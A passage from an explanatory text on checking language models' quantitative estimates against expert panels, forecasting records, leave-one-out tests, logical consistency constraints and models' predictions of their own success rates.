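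The human answers had problems too. Besides the expert who seems to have ignored a baseline, another gave the same estimate of a quantity at all five levels of AI ability. Some experts' stated ranges also reflected their uncertainty better than others'. Someone whose estimate is far from everyone else's has reason to be less certain, so Murray and colleagues checked whether each expert gave wider ranges when further from the group's average. The correlation was 0.8 for one expert and 0.08 for another, and averaged 0.38. An estimate outside an expert's range may therefore mean only that the expert was overconfident.

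### Which way the models differ

Murray and colleagues thought that Sonnet 4.5 resembled the more conservative human experts and that its totals might be too low. Lorenz and Fritz's rerun of the study shows why it would be a mistake to conclude from this that language models underestimate quantities and to adjust their answers upwards. The table gives the second-round medians for the strongest AI system.

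| | Baseline | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Groups × attempts | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

GPT-5.1's panel expected about 30% fewer attacks than the human experts, and Opus 4.1's expected about 13 times as many as the experts. Adjusting Opus's figure upwards would have moved it further from the experts' figure. Whether a model's estimate is above or below the experts' can also depend on the question. With the weakest AI system, the human experts' first-round estimates of the number of groups averaged 22, compared with 12 for GPT-5.1 and 17 for Opus 4.1.

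Anthropic made both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, so nobody could have predicted the direction from the developer alone. The two research teams also used different procedures. In its prompt, SaferAI told the simulated experts to allow for practical obstacles and asked about one test task at a time, which may have lowered Sonnet's estimates. A correction worked out for one model and prompt therefore needs checking before anyone applies it to a different model or prompt.

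The comparison also depends on the choice of average. With the strongest system, the human experts' median of 30 groups is almost the same as GPT-5.1's 27, but their mean in the first round was 52, nearly twice GPT-5.1's. Some of the difference between 52 and 30 may come from revisions between the rounds, but a median also gives little weight to experts who expect a very large increase. GPT-5.1 agreed with the typical expert, but its panel had no members comparable to the experts who raised the mean. This difference would affect the expected damage, which depends on the mean.

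### Similar reasons, different numbers

The experts' written reasons provide another comparison. Lorenz and Fritz had GPT-5.5 look for 11 patterns of reasoning in 1,862 explanations from the ransomware study.

| Pattern | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a technical limit on what AI can do | 25% | 80% | 62% |
| Expresses real uncertainty | 66% | 95% | 31% |
| Mentions the panel's average or feedback | 1% | 46% | 50% |
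| Average length, in characters | 234 | 736 | 414 |

GPT-5.1's lead is probably due in large part to its longer explanations, which have more room for every pattern. Length can't explain why Opus 4.1 expressed uncertainty less than half as often as the human experts. Opus 4.1 gave the highest estimates on the most open-ended questions, with fewer written warnings. The experts' low rate of mentioning the panel's average is misleading, because they moved towards the average but almost never wrote that they had.

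The patterns explained very little of the variation in the estimates. The panel and the question accounted for 27.1% of it, and adding all 11 patterns raised this to 28.9%. For example, the estimates of 27 and 175 criminal groups came with much the same list of limits. A reviewer who approves an estimate because its reasons sound like an expert's has checked that the model considered relevant factors, but not how much weight it gave them.

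### The sea-level study

The sea-level study is less suitable for a fair comparison. It dates from 2019, well before the training data of GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 ends, so both models may have read it. Lorenz and Fritz acknowledge that they can't exclude contamination. They also argue that the estimates extend to 2300, beyond anything a model could have memorised. A model can't have memorised the actual sea level in 2300, but it could have memorised the experts' published estimates for that year.

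Lorenz and Fritz could use the answers of 14 of the original panel's 22 specialists. They repeatedly drew random samples of five from these to match the size of the models' panels. Comparing all 14 with 14 experts simulated on GPT-5.1 gave almost the same result, so panel size made little difference.

For 2050 with high warming, both models' medians were about 65 mm, roughly half the human experts' median of 120 mm. For 2300 with high warming, GPT-5.1's median was still about half the experts' median. Opus 4.1's median was no longer below the experts' and was 2.6 times GPT-5.1's.

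Lorenz and Fritz describe the models as close to the human experts in the near term and further away later on. This is right in millimetres, since a gap of 55 mm is small next to the estimates for 2300. In proportion, however, both models were already as far from the experts in 2050 as GPT-5.1 was in 2300, with estimates about half as large as the experts'. That difference would matter to someone planning a sea wall for 2050.

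If the models had reproduced the 2019 results, their estimates would probably have been closer to them. But contamination can take other forms, and the models' training data also included several more years of climate research, which could have moved their estimates away from those of experts who answered before it existed. A difference from the 2019 panel could therefore be a mistake or an improvement, and the comparison can't show which. All three panels, however, gave wider ranges for later years and for more warming, and their ranges extended further above the median than below it.

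### Judging research proposals

Experts also make judgements that aren't estimates of a quantity, such as which of two research plans is better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could match AI safety researchers' judgements of this kind. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, such as how to test defences when real attacks look nothing like the test set. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

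The researchers agreed surprisingly little. Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of researchers outside their pair 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Among judgements made with strong confidence after the discussions, the figure was 68%. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread a proposal.

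For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other, and they counted that preference as the correct answer. To estimate other experts' accuracy, they took a score for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed it with the first researcher. This gave an accuracy of 77%. For the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals, accuracy was 83%.

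The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs at maximum reasoning effort and 48% at low effort. The lowest score was about 41%. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, and almost all the other models were too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing. A model's strength on other tests was a poor guide to how closely it agreed with these researchers. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the strongest models on other tests, but their scores here were also indistinguishable from guessing.

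However, Fable 5 was wrong more often when both proposals in a pair answered the same question. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, so for its overall score to be 60%, it must have been right on only about a quarter of the other 18. Guessing would have got about half of them right.

The likely reason is that the models used a different standard. Under the scoring guide, the researchers were not supposed to focus on how well a proposal answered its question. The models had the same guide but still gave the answer's fit to the question a lot of weight. This fit seemed to drive 42% of their decisions on proposals that shared a question, compared with 5% on the rest. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points. Swapping the order of the proposals also changed a model's stated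 preference by up to 25 points.

The 77% applies to pairs that the researchers chose because one person was confident and the scores were far apart, so it doesn't measure experts' general accuracy at this task. On an unselected set, where the experts agreed about half the time, models might not have looked any worse than people. Also, no one has carried out both proposals in each pair to find out which produced better research. If a model preferred the one that would have succeeded and the researchers preferred the other, the test would count the model as wrong.

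### What agreement with fallible experts proves

Lorenz and Fritz treat agreement with experts only as supporting evidence. They would reject a method that ignored relevant facts or did badly on similar questions with known answers, but not one that merely disagreed with a panel, because the panel could be wrong. In the malware study, the panels' averages on the hardest task were 71.7% and 38.0%, so at least one of them was off by at least 16.8 points, whatever the true probability is. A model that gives the same estimate as a panel also has the same error.

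How much agreement proves depends on how easily a poor model could have achieved it. Suppose an analyst starts with even odds that a model is accurate, and an accurate model would match the experts 80% of the time. If an inaccurate one would match them only 20% of the time, a match raises the probability that the model is accurate to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 80\%$$

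If an inaccurate model would match the experts 60% of the time, perhaps because it stays near the same baseline or has read the same articles, the result is only 57%. An analyst can make a match more informative by choosing questions on which the experts moved far from the baseline, shuffling the order, and using unpublished expert answers. Calculating how well a few simple rules would do, as above for the malware study, takes minutes.

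A shared scoring system can also produce agreement. *Automating Cyber Risk Assessment With Public LLMs* (Unal and Celiktas, 2026) compared ten senior security experts with two older models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 15 scenarios involving software flaws. The models' scores correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 with the experts' median. The experts' Cronbach's alpha, which measures how reliable a group's combined score is, was 0.996. If the ten experts were roughly interchangeable, the formula given earlier for averaging several runs puts the correlation between any two of them at about 0.96. On that assumption, the models agreed with the experts' median about as well as the experts agreed with one another.

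These models had much less freedom than the ones answering the malware question. They read each scenario and fitted the facts to a fixed list of factors, such as whether a patch was available. A formula then calculated the score, using weights from a survey of 101 security professionals. The high correlations are good evidence that the models could extract the relevant facts from the scenarios. But nobody compared the scores with later attacks, so the correlations don't show that the scores predict which flaws will do the most damage. Constant errors also don't affect correlation, so a model that scored every scenario two points too high could still have a correlation of 1.

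Disagreement is often more useful because it gives the analyst something specific to investigate. The gap on the ransom question came from ambiguous wording, the one on Unbreakable from a misleading figure in the briefing, and the one in *TASTE* from an instruction that the models weren't following. The analyst could find each cause only because the researchers had recorded reasons as well as answers. The gap between 30 and 175 criminal groups is still unexplained, so an analyst should run the risk model with both figures instead of choosing the one that matches the experts.

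### Forecasters and events with known outcomes

For questions about real events, researchers can score both experts and models against what happened, so they don't have to treat the experts as correct. Metaculus, a website that runs forecasting contests, regularly compares professional forecasters with bots, which are forecasting programs built on language models. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots that summer by an average of 0.26 points per question. The difference was far from statistically significant ($p = 0.935$).

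| Period | Bots' score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of zero would mean that the two teams did equally well. The bots had almost caught up by spring 2026, and the small improvement since then could be chance. The result doesn't prove that the teams were equally good, because scores vary so much from question to question that a modest advantage for either team could go unnoticed. The professionals still did better as individuals. They took the top four places, but only six of the top ten, down from nine the season before.

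The choice of bots also mattered. A team of all 274 scored −12.08, so the near-tie applies to the best systems, not to any model an analyst happens to have. Simulated experts on a panel usually haven't been selected for past performance, because questions with no observable answer provide no record of it.

In September 2026, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to the public, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches and cautions against concluding from them that AI equals human forecasters.

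The same forecaster thinks models still have worse judgement than people, and their main advantage is the amount of research they can do. In half an hour, a model can do work that would take the forecaster a week, such as reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic. It can also base almost every part of a forecast on historical records. This helps a lot when forecasting an election or a papal visit. There is much less to look up for the malware question, so a good forecasting record is only weak evidence that a model's estimate for that question is accurate.

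## Checking answers against measured results and logical constraints

Analysts can check a model's answers in two other ways that don't rely on experts' opinions. They can ask the model about similar quantities that have already been measured and see how far off its answers are. They can also ask several related questions and look for answers that cannot all be true. Failing these checks is a good reason to distrust the model's estimate of an unobservable quantity, though passing them doesn't prove the estimate is right.

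### Hiding a known success rate

Lorenz and Fritz's test with hidden success rates is a *leave-one-out test*, in which the researcher hides each known result in turn and has the model estimate it from the others. They used three sets of hacking tasks. Cybench had success rates for 20 AI agents, CyberGym had them for 23, and BountyBench had 30 rates, for ten agents at three types of task. The results below are for simulated experts who saw full descriptions of the agents and tasks.

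The table gives the correlation between the estimates and the true rates, followed by the average error in percentage points.

| Model | BountyBench | Cybench | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.97, 5.7 | 0.97, 4.5 | 0.91, 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.95, 6.1 | 0.98, 4.9 | 0.93, 4.9 |
| GLM-5 | 0.96, 6.3 | 0.97, 4.2 | 0.94, 5.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.96, 5.9 | 0.98, 4.0 | 0.92, 5.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.94, 7.3 | 0.74, 10.8 | 0.86, 6.0 |

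Every model did much better than guessing the average of the remaining rates, which would have given errors of 12.3, 20.0 and 16.7 points. Two open models, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, did about as well as the two frontier models. Llama 4 Maverick, the only one that doesn't reason at length before answering, did clearly worse on Cybench.

However, guessing the average is an easy method to beat. On BountyBench, the agents found at most 12.5% of the flaws but repaired 25–90% of them, so an estimator can get a high correlation just by knowing that finding flaws is harder. Guessing the average for each type of task gives a correlation of 0.79. On Cybench, a harder method to beat would be copying the score of the most closely related agent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 17.5% of the tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 20%, so using one score to estimate the other would be off by only 2.5 percentage points.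 One pair doesn't show how well this would work for all 20 agents, but that would be quick to calculate.

The largest errors on CyberGym came when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel could see. This matters for the malware question, which often concerns AI systems stronger than any that exist. An analyst could test this by hiding all the best agents at once and asking the panel to estimate their scores.

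### Calibration error and the Brier score

Lorenz and Fritz also calculated the expected calibration error, which here is the average gap between estimated and true rates across ten bins. The error was between 1.6 and 4.1 points for the two frontier models.

The calibration error can be much smaller than the average error because mistakes in opposite directions cancel within a bin. If two agents have true rates of 30% and 40% and a model estimates 35% for both, the average error is 5 points and the calibration error is zero. On BountyBench, GPT-5.1's average error was 5.7 points and its calibration error was 1.6.

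Even perfect estimates would show some calibration error, because the published rates vary by chance. An agent that solves half of all tasks like those in Cybench could score 35% or 65% on a set of 40. Lorenz and Fritz simulated a perfectly calibrated panel 10,000 times and found that chance alone could produce a calibration error of about 4 or 5 points on Cybench and BountyBench. All five models were within that range, but this reflects the small number of tasks as much as the models' calibration. Only CyberGym, with 1,507 tasks, was large enough to distinguish small calibration errors from chance. Chance could explain only 0.6 points of error there, and the models' errors were 2.1 to 4.5 points, so they were slightly miscalibrated on that set.

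The *Brier score* measures accuracy and calibration together. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If an agent's true success rate is $q$ and the estimate is $\hat q$, the average score over its tasks is

$$q(1-\hat q)^2 + (1-q)\hat q^2 = q(1-q) + (\hat q - q)^2$$

Suppose the true rate is 0.40 and the estimate is 0.50. The score is

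$$0.40 \times 0.60 + 0.10^2 = 0.24 + 0.01 = 0.25$$

Even a perfect estimate of the success rate would have a Brier score of 0.24, because the success rate doesn't show which tasks the agent will solve. Most of a Brier score can therefore come from the tasks rather than the estimator's errors. On Cybench, Llama 4 Maverick's average error was more than twice GPT-5.1's, but its Brier score was only 16% higher (0.170 against 0.146).

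For this reason it helps to split the score into parts. Pooled over all three sets, GPT-5.1's score was

$$0.129 = 0.163 - 0.040 + 0.006$$

The first number is the score for predicting the same overall success rate for every agent. GPT-5.1 gained 0.040 by distinguishing strong agents from weak ones and easy tasks from hard ones, and lost 0.006 through miscalibration. About 95% of the underlying results came from CyberGym, so the gain and loss mostly reflect that set.

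### How often the true value was in the stated range

Each simulated expert also gave a range of plausible values, but only 39 to 80% of these ranges contained the true rate, depending on the set of tasks. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading the ranges as confidence intervals. But a risk model like SaferAI's needs ranges with a known meaning, because their width affects the total.

An analyst could widen the ranges until they contain the true value as often as they should. If errors follow a bell curve centred on the estimate, a range that holds the true value 39% of the time must become about 3.2 times as wide to hold it 90% of the time, and one that holds it 80% of the time must become about 1.3 times as wide. The large difference between these corrections suggests that a correction worked out on one set of hacking exercises might not suit another, let alone an attack on a real company.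 Three times the stated width would be a cautious guess to start from.

### Whether the models had memorised the results

A model whose training data included the Cybench scores could pass the test by reproducing them. BountyBench and CyberGym appeared in May and June 2025, after both frontier models' training cutoffs. An early version of Cybench appeared in August 2024, before both cutoffs, so Lorenz and Fritz ran two further checks on it.

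In the first, they asked each model for an agent's Cybench score without giving it any other scores or descriptions. GPT-5.1 was wrong by 18.9 points on average and Opus 4.1 by 13.4, compared with 4.5 and 4.9 in the main test, so the models weren't simply reciting memorised scores. But a model might have partly memorised a score and recall it better when given the others.

The second check avoids this by using only agents whose results appeared after the model's training data ends, which left 11 for GPT-5.1 and 8 for Opus 4.1. The average error rose from 4.5 to 5.3 points for GPT-5.1 and from 4.9 to 6.7 for Opus 4.1. Both increases could be due to chance, although with so few agents the check could miss a modest effect of memory. The models also ranked the newer agents about as well as they had ranked the full set.

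Some of the agents' descriptions, which Lorenz and Fritz generated automatically from developers' documentation, also hint at the answer. The Cybench description of Claude Opus 4 mentions its "higher success rate" and substantially better reasoning about cybersecurity. This gives the simulated experts a reason to guess high, though not the number itself, for an agent they could not have read about in training because it came out after both models' cutoffs. Most of the accuracy in the ablation came from the agents' names, so the hints may have made little difference. Deleting the hints and rerunning the test would show whether they mattered.

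### Estimates that fall as the tasks get harder

The second kind of check is for contradictions. In SaferAI's scenarios, an AI system that can solve a harder test task can also solve every easier one, so criminals using it should succeed at least as often as those using a system that can solve only the easier tasks. Yet the simulated experts sometimes gave a lower estimate for a harder task. When Murray and colleagues combined the estimates for the steps, the simulated experts' total risk also fell in places as the AI system became more capable, whereas the human experts' total rose steadily.

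Murray and colleagues suggest two possible causes. One is that the simulated experts paid too much attention to how closely the named task resembled the attack step. For example, a hard puzzle about breaking encryption has little to do with getting into a company's network, so an expert might wrongly expect little help from a system that can solve it, forgetting that the system can also solve easier, more relevant tasks.

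Alternatively, the task ranking may be wrong, as several human experts suspected for Unbreakable. BountyBench had no good measure of difficulty, so the team had a language model rank the tasks in four ways, such as by repeatedly picking the easiest one left, and combined the four lists. A cybersecurity expert then checked part of the result. If a supposedly harder task is actually easier, a lower estimate for it might show good judgement. The steady rise in the human experts' estimates doesn't confirm the ranking, since it may have come from seeing all the tasks side by side.

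A harder task may also get a lower estimate by chance. Suppose the next level up truly adds 2 points, and a panel's average at each level has a standard deviation of 2 points when the analyst repeats the elicitation. The difference between two averages then has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, and the harder task will get the lower estimate about 24% of the time. An analyst should repeat the elicitation at both levels before treating a fall as a contradiction. If the fall persists, the written reasons may show whether the model forgot the easier tasks or disagreed with the ranking.

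The rule also has an exception, because criminals who rely too heavily on a system that seems expert might do worse than those who check its work. A simulated expert could give this reason without contradicting itself, since it would be challenging the assumption that attackers use the system well.

### Stronger attackers, better defenders and a second set of tasks

Varying a group's skill or a target's defences gives similar tests. With the same AI system, a more skilled group should succeed at least as often as a less skilled one, and better defences should not make an attack easier. Murray and colleagues report that their simulated experts' estimates moved in the expected directions when the team varied the attackers' ability and the target's defences. In another test with known answers, the simulated experts read Cybench task descriptions and predicted how long humans took to solve the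 tasks. They picked up differences in difficulty there too.

Getting the direction of a change right is a low standard, since almost anyone would guess that a better defended company is harder to attack. A model could meet it and still be wrong about the size of every change. Testing moderate changes to the scenario would be more demanding. For instance, adding a security measure that blocks only one method of attack should lower the overall estimate a little, but not the estimates for steps that don't use that method.

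Murray and colleagues also compared the simulated experts' estimates for AI systems that have scores on both Cybench and BountyBench. A system's two scores describe the same set of abilities, so estimates based on either one should be close. The two estimates never differed by more than 3.6 percentage points, or 5.73% in relative terms, and the team concluded that the method was internally consistent.

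Over five steps of an attack, a gap of 5.73% at each step would still compound to about 32%. The match would also be less impressive if most estimates stayed near the baseline, because two sets of cautious answers will agree whatever the scores are. A useful check would compare the gap with how far the estimates move when the AI system's score changes a lot. A gap of 3.6 points is small if they move by 30 points, but large if they move by only 5.

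### Consistency checks on forecasts

Researchers have developed more general checks for models that forecast real events. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) sets out rules that any set of probabilities must obey:

| Check | Rule |
|---|---|
| Negation | The chances that an event happens and that it doesn't add up to 100% |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of the same event get the same probability |
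| Consequence | If A guarantees B, then A is no more likely than B |
| And/or | $P(A) + P(B) = P(A \text{ or } B) + P(A \text{ and } B)$ |

Logical constraints work equally well when nobody can observe the outcome. Suppose a model estimates a 30% chance that criminals can get into a network by phishing and a 40% chance that they can get in through a software flaw. It then estimates a 60% chance that at least one method works and a 20% chance that both do. The two pairs should have the same sum, but the first adds up to 70% and the second to 80%, so at least one of the four answers must be wrong, though the check doesn't identify which.

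Recent systems still fail such checks. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 with web search on questions published between May and July 2026. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote related ones, such as a question about the opposite event, or a series of questions about events that each guarantee the next. GPT-5.1 answered every question separately.

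The root-mean-square gap between 100% and the summed probabilities of an event and its opposite was 22 percentage points. For sets of outcomes of which exactly one had to happen, it was 47 points. Squaring gives large gaps extra weight, so many gaps were probably much smaller. For series of events whose probabilities had to follow a set order, neighbouring pairs violated that order by only about 2 points on average, counting correctly ordered pairs as zero.

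The earlier *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion, finding that most models already handle mutually exclusive and nested events correctly. The two results may be compatible. A model can recognise that only one candidate can win an election and still give the candidates probabilities that add up to 130% if it researches each one in a separate conversation. SaferAI's simulated experts were open to the same problem because they also answered about one level at a time.

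The related questions can contain mistakes too. A second model rejected 35 of the 404 sets of outcomes in which exactly one was supposed to happen. An analyst who finds a contradiction should reread the questions before concluding that the answers are wrong.

### Why removing contradictions may not help

Yuan and colleagues give an example of how hard it is to repair inconsistent answers. A model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. This is impossible, since anyone who wins by 5% has also won by 1%. The smallest change that removes the contradiction is to set both to 45%. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. But if they are 40% and 30%, the repair changes the first forecast from exactly right to wrong.

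Even in the second case, the two forecasts improve as a pair. The sum of their squared errors falls from 0.040 to 0.025, and it follows from geometry that this kind of repair never increases the sum if the rule is correct. However, the combined improvement doesn't help someone who needs only the first forecast.

Yuan and colleagues compared several repairs. Negative numbers in the table mean improvements over GPT-5.1's original forecasts, and the Brier score is calculated on only the original questions.

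| Method | Brier score | Totals that should be 100% | Events in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained to reconcile forecasts | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Smallest change that removes contradictions | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Language model without special training | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

The last row gives the clearest evidence that more consistent forecasts aren't necessarily more accurate. An untrained model removed every contradiction but made the forecasts worse. The best method used a small model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which read the reasoning behind all the related forecasts before revising them. Without that reasoning, its improvement in the Brier score fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. Averaging ten runs also produced much of the improvement, which suggests that some contradictions were due to random variation.

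This training requires questions with recorded outcomes, which malware estimates lack. An analyst could train a model on ordinary forecasts and then use it to estimate malware risks, but couldn't check whether the improvement carried over. It seems better to use contradictions to identify which answers to investigate, and to keep the original answers alongside any repaired ones.

### From test scores to real harm

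In the leave-one-out test, a language model predicts an AI agent's score on a set of exercises. To answer the malware question, it has to infer from such a result what criminals could achieve. Its accuracy on the test therefore doesn't show how well it makes that inference.

Specialists also have to make this step by judgement. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI models had several hypothetical abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Researchers can measure whether a model matches the virologists, but the fivefold increase in risk is the experts' opinion about what would follow.

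Hacking exercises may not measure everything an attacker needs. Irregular, a company that tests AI systems' hacking ability, points out in *Introducing SOLVE+* that a real attacker must link many tasks together, avoid detection and keep to a plan from the first intrusion to the theft of data. Murray and colleagues considered about two dozen sets of tests for their risk models and found none suited to social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving access. They had to assume that general progress on hacking exercises is also some evidence of progress in this skill.

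AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tests AI models on whole attacks using *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into and move through over many steps. In 2026, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both of AISI's ranges. A leave-one-out test on results like these would be closer to the malware question than one on isolated exercises. But ranges can't measure how many new criminal groups would form or how much their victims would pay, and models and experts differed most in their estimates of those quantities.

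The analyst can look for closer substitutes for each quantity. For the number of groups, they could give the model earlier counts of active ransomware gangs and ask it to estimate the count for a year after its training data ends. This would still provide little evidence about the effect of AI, but a model that can't estimate ordinary growth in the number of gangs is unlikely to estimate AI-driven growth well.

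### Predicting an experiment in advance

An *uplift experiment* compares people working with and without an AI system, and can test one part of the step from AI ability to harm. In their December 2025 methodology paper, Murray and colleagues planned to *preregister* predictions of such experiments, or publish them before the results exist. They expected these experiments to be the least noisy source of measured results that they could predict.

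Preregistration solves two of the problems above. No model can have memorised a result that doesn't exist yet, and the analyst can't adjust the prompt until the estimate matches. The preregistration should state the exact wording, the model, the range and the rule for combining answers. Predictions from human experts and from a simple rule, such as "no change from the baseline", would show whether the model added anything.

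One experiment gives only a rough answer. Suppose a model predicts that AI access will raise participants' success rate from 25% to 50%, and an experiment with 50 people in each group finds that increase. The margin of error on the 25-point increase is about 18 points either way, so the true increase could be anything from 7 to 43 points. The result would count against a prediction of no effect, but it would be compatible with predictions of both 10 and 25 points. Testing the method as a whole would take many such predictions, preferably including some for tasks on which AI should help very little.

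Murray and colleagues also want to compare predictions with records of real attacks, because participants in an experiment aren't criminals attacking a company. One of their models predicts that once AI can solve all the BountyBench tasks, each criminal group will carry out many more attacks that both encrypt and steal data. The increase should be large enough for security companies to notice. It would be hard to attribute to AI, because AI systems and criminal methods change at the same time, and attackers may use either the best commercial system or a weaker one they can download. The team therefore recommends recording the abilities of both kinds of system at each date. The lack of an increase would be easier to interpret. If a risk model predicts ten times the damage and the yearly records show no change, the model's estimates need revising.

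## When a model is asked about its own abilities and conduct

Questions about a model's own abilities and conduct read like hypotheticals, but the answers can be checked. If a model says it could solve a hacking exercise, an analyst can give it the exercise. If it says it would refuse a dishonest order, the analyst can give it one in a test. The malware question can't be checked this way because nobody can run the attack.

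### Asking first, then testing

1. Describe the task or situation in one conversation, and ask the model how likely it is to succeed, or how often it would act in a certain way. Tell it not to attempt the task.
2. Give the model the task or situation itself in a new conversation, with the same tools and settings, and don't mention the prediction. Repeat this if the model's behaviour varies.
3. Compare the predicted rates with the observed ones over many tasks or situations.

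Testing the model in a new conversation matters because a model that can see its prediction may act to fulfil it. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) studied whether AI agents can forecast how long they will take. In the first design, the agent wrote its forecast and then did the work. A later design separated the two because making a forecast could change how long the agent worked.

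Another problem is that reasoning models can solve a short task in their hidden reasoning before estimating whether they can solve it. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, prevented this by switching reasoning off for short tasks, so their results on those tasks describe the models without reasoning.

Here is an invented example. A model sees 100 programming tasks and gives itself a 90% chance on 50 of them and a 60% chance on the rest, for an average of 75%. In new conversations it solves 30 of the first group and 10 of the second, or 40% overall. Its estimates are 35 points too high on average, but they still contain information, because it solved three times as many tasks in the first group. AUROC, the measure used earlier for probes, is here the chance that a random solved task had a higher estimate than a random failed one, counting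 ties as half:

$$\frac{30}{40}\times\frac{40}{60}+\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{30}{40}\times\frac{20}{60}+\frac{10}{40}\times\frac{40}{60}\right)\approx 0.71$$

Guessing would give 0.5. Someone could use this model's ranking to decide which tasks to hand over, but would have to correct its probabilities before using them in a risk model.

A model's forecasts can also be accurate on average without tracking how long each task takes. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko had agents rebuild computer programs, Claude Opus 4.8 forecast 99 minutes on average and took 85. But it forecast roughly an hour and a half for most programs, however long they took. GPT-5.5 made similar forecasts but finished in 17.5 minutes on average, so Opus's average was close only because its usual forecast happened to be near its usual time.

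### Predicting success

Kadavath and colleagues (2022) asked models for the probability that they knew the answer to a factual question. Later researchers have asked about tasks that take many steps. Barkan and colleagues first gave 1,140 short Python tasks to Llama, GPT and Claude models released up to late 2025. Every model overestimated its success rate, although the prompt included a warning that a wrong prediction could be very costly. Most models were better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to succeed. Stronger models made better estimates only within the Claude family.

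In a second experiment, the models chose whether to accept each of nine successive programming contracts, earning $1 for a correct solution and losing $1 for a wrong one. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve about half. Even after seeing their own failures, all the models kept predicting success more than half the time. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned to decline more contracts and earned more, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed. The models' decisions were largely consistent with their stated probabilities of success, so most of the bad decisions came from bad estimates.

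*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 harder tasks that required repairs to real software. One copy of a model did the repair, and another estimated the chance of success, either from the task and the existing code or after reading the finished repair.

| Model | Repairs that worked | Estimate after reading the repair | AUROC before the repair | AUROC after reading it |
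|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Reading the repair didn't improve the ranking and may have made it worse, though 100 tasks are too few to be sure. In one case where the repair failed, a copy that had seen only the task estimated a 45% chance of success and named a technical detail the model might get wrong. A copy that had also read the plausible-looking repair estimated 82%.

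Telling the copy to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced overconfidence by up to 15 points. With GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad repairs equally, so subtracting a constant would have had the same effect. With the other two models, estimates fell further for bad repairs, but the difference could be due to chance. Agreement between the models did not mean they were right either. Before any repair, all three predicted the same outcome for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

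The gap was similarly large in a study of mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. After the researchers removed problems that were unclear or already solved, 87 remained. The model gave itself an average chance of 61.7% on these and solved nine (10.3%). A forecaster who answered 50% every time would have had a better Brier score. The AUROC was 0.71, and the model solved four of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance, compared with five of the other 70.

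Part of that gap may come from how the researchers selected the problems. Suppose a model's estimates are too high for some problems and too low for others, but right on average. If it lists only the problems it thinks it can probably solve, the list will contain many of the overestimates and few of the underestimates. Asking about problems that somebody else has chosen avoids this. The attempts also had no fixed budget, so 10.3% isn't the success rate for the one or two working sessions the researchers had asked the model to imagine.

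### Whether models always overrate themselves

Recent models err in different directions when judging their own work. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents that had rebuilt a program how well they had done. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by an average of 20 points, but Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its own, typically by more than 10 points.

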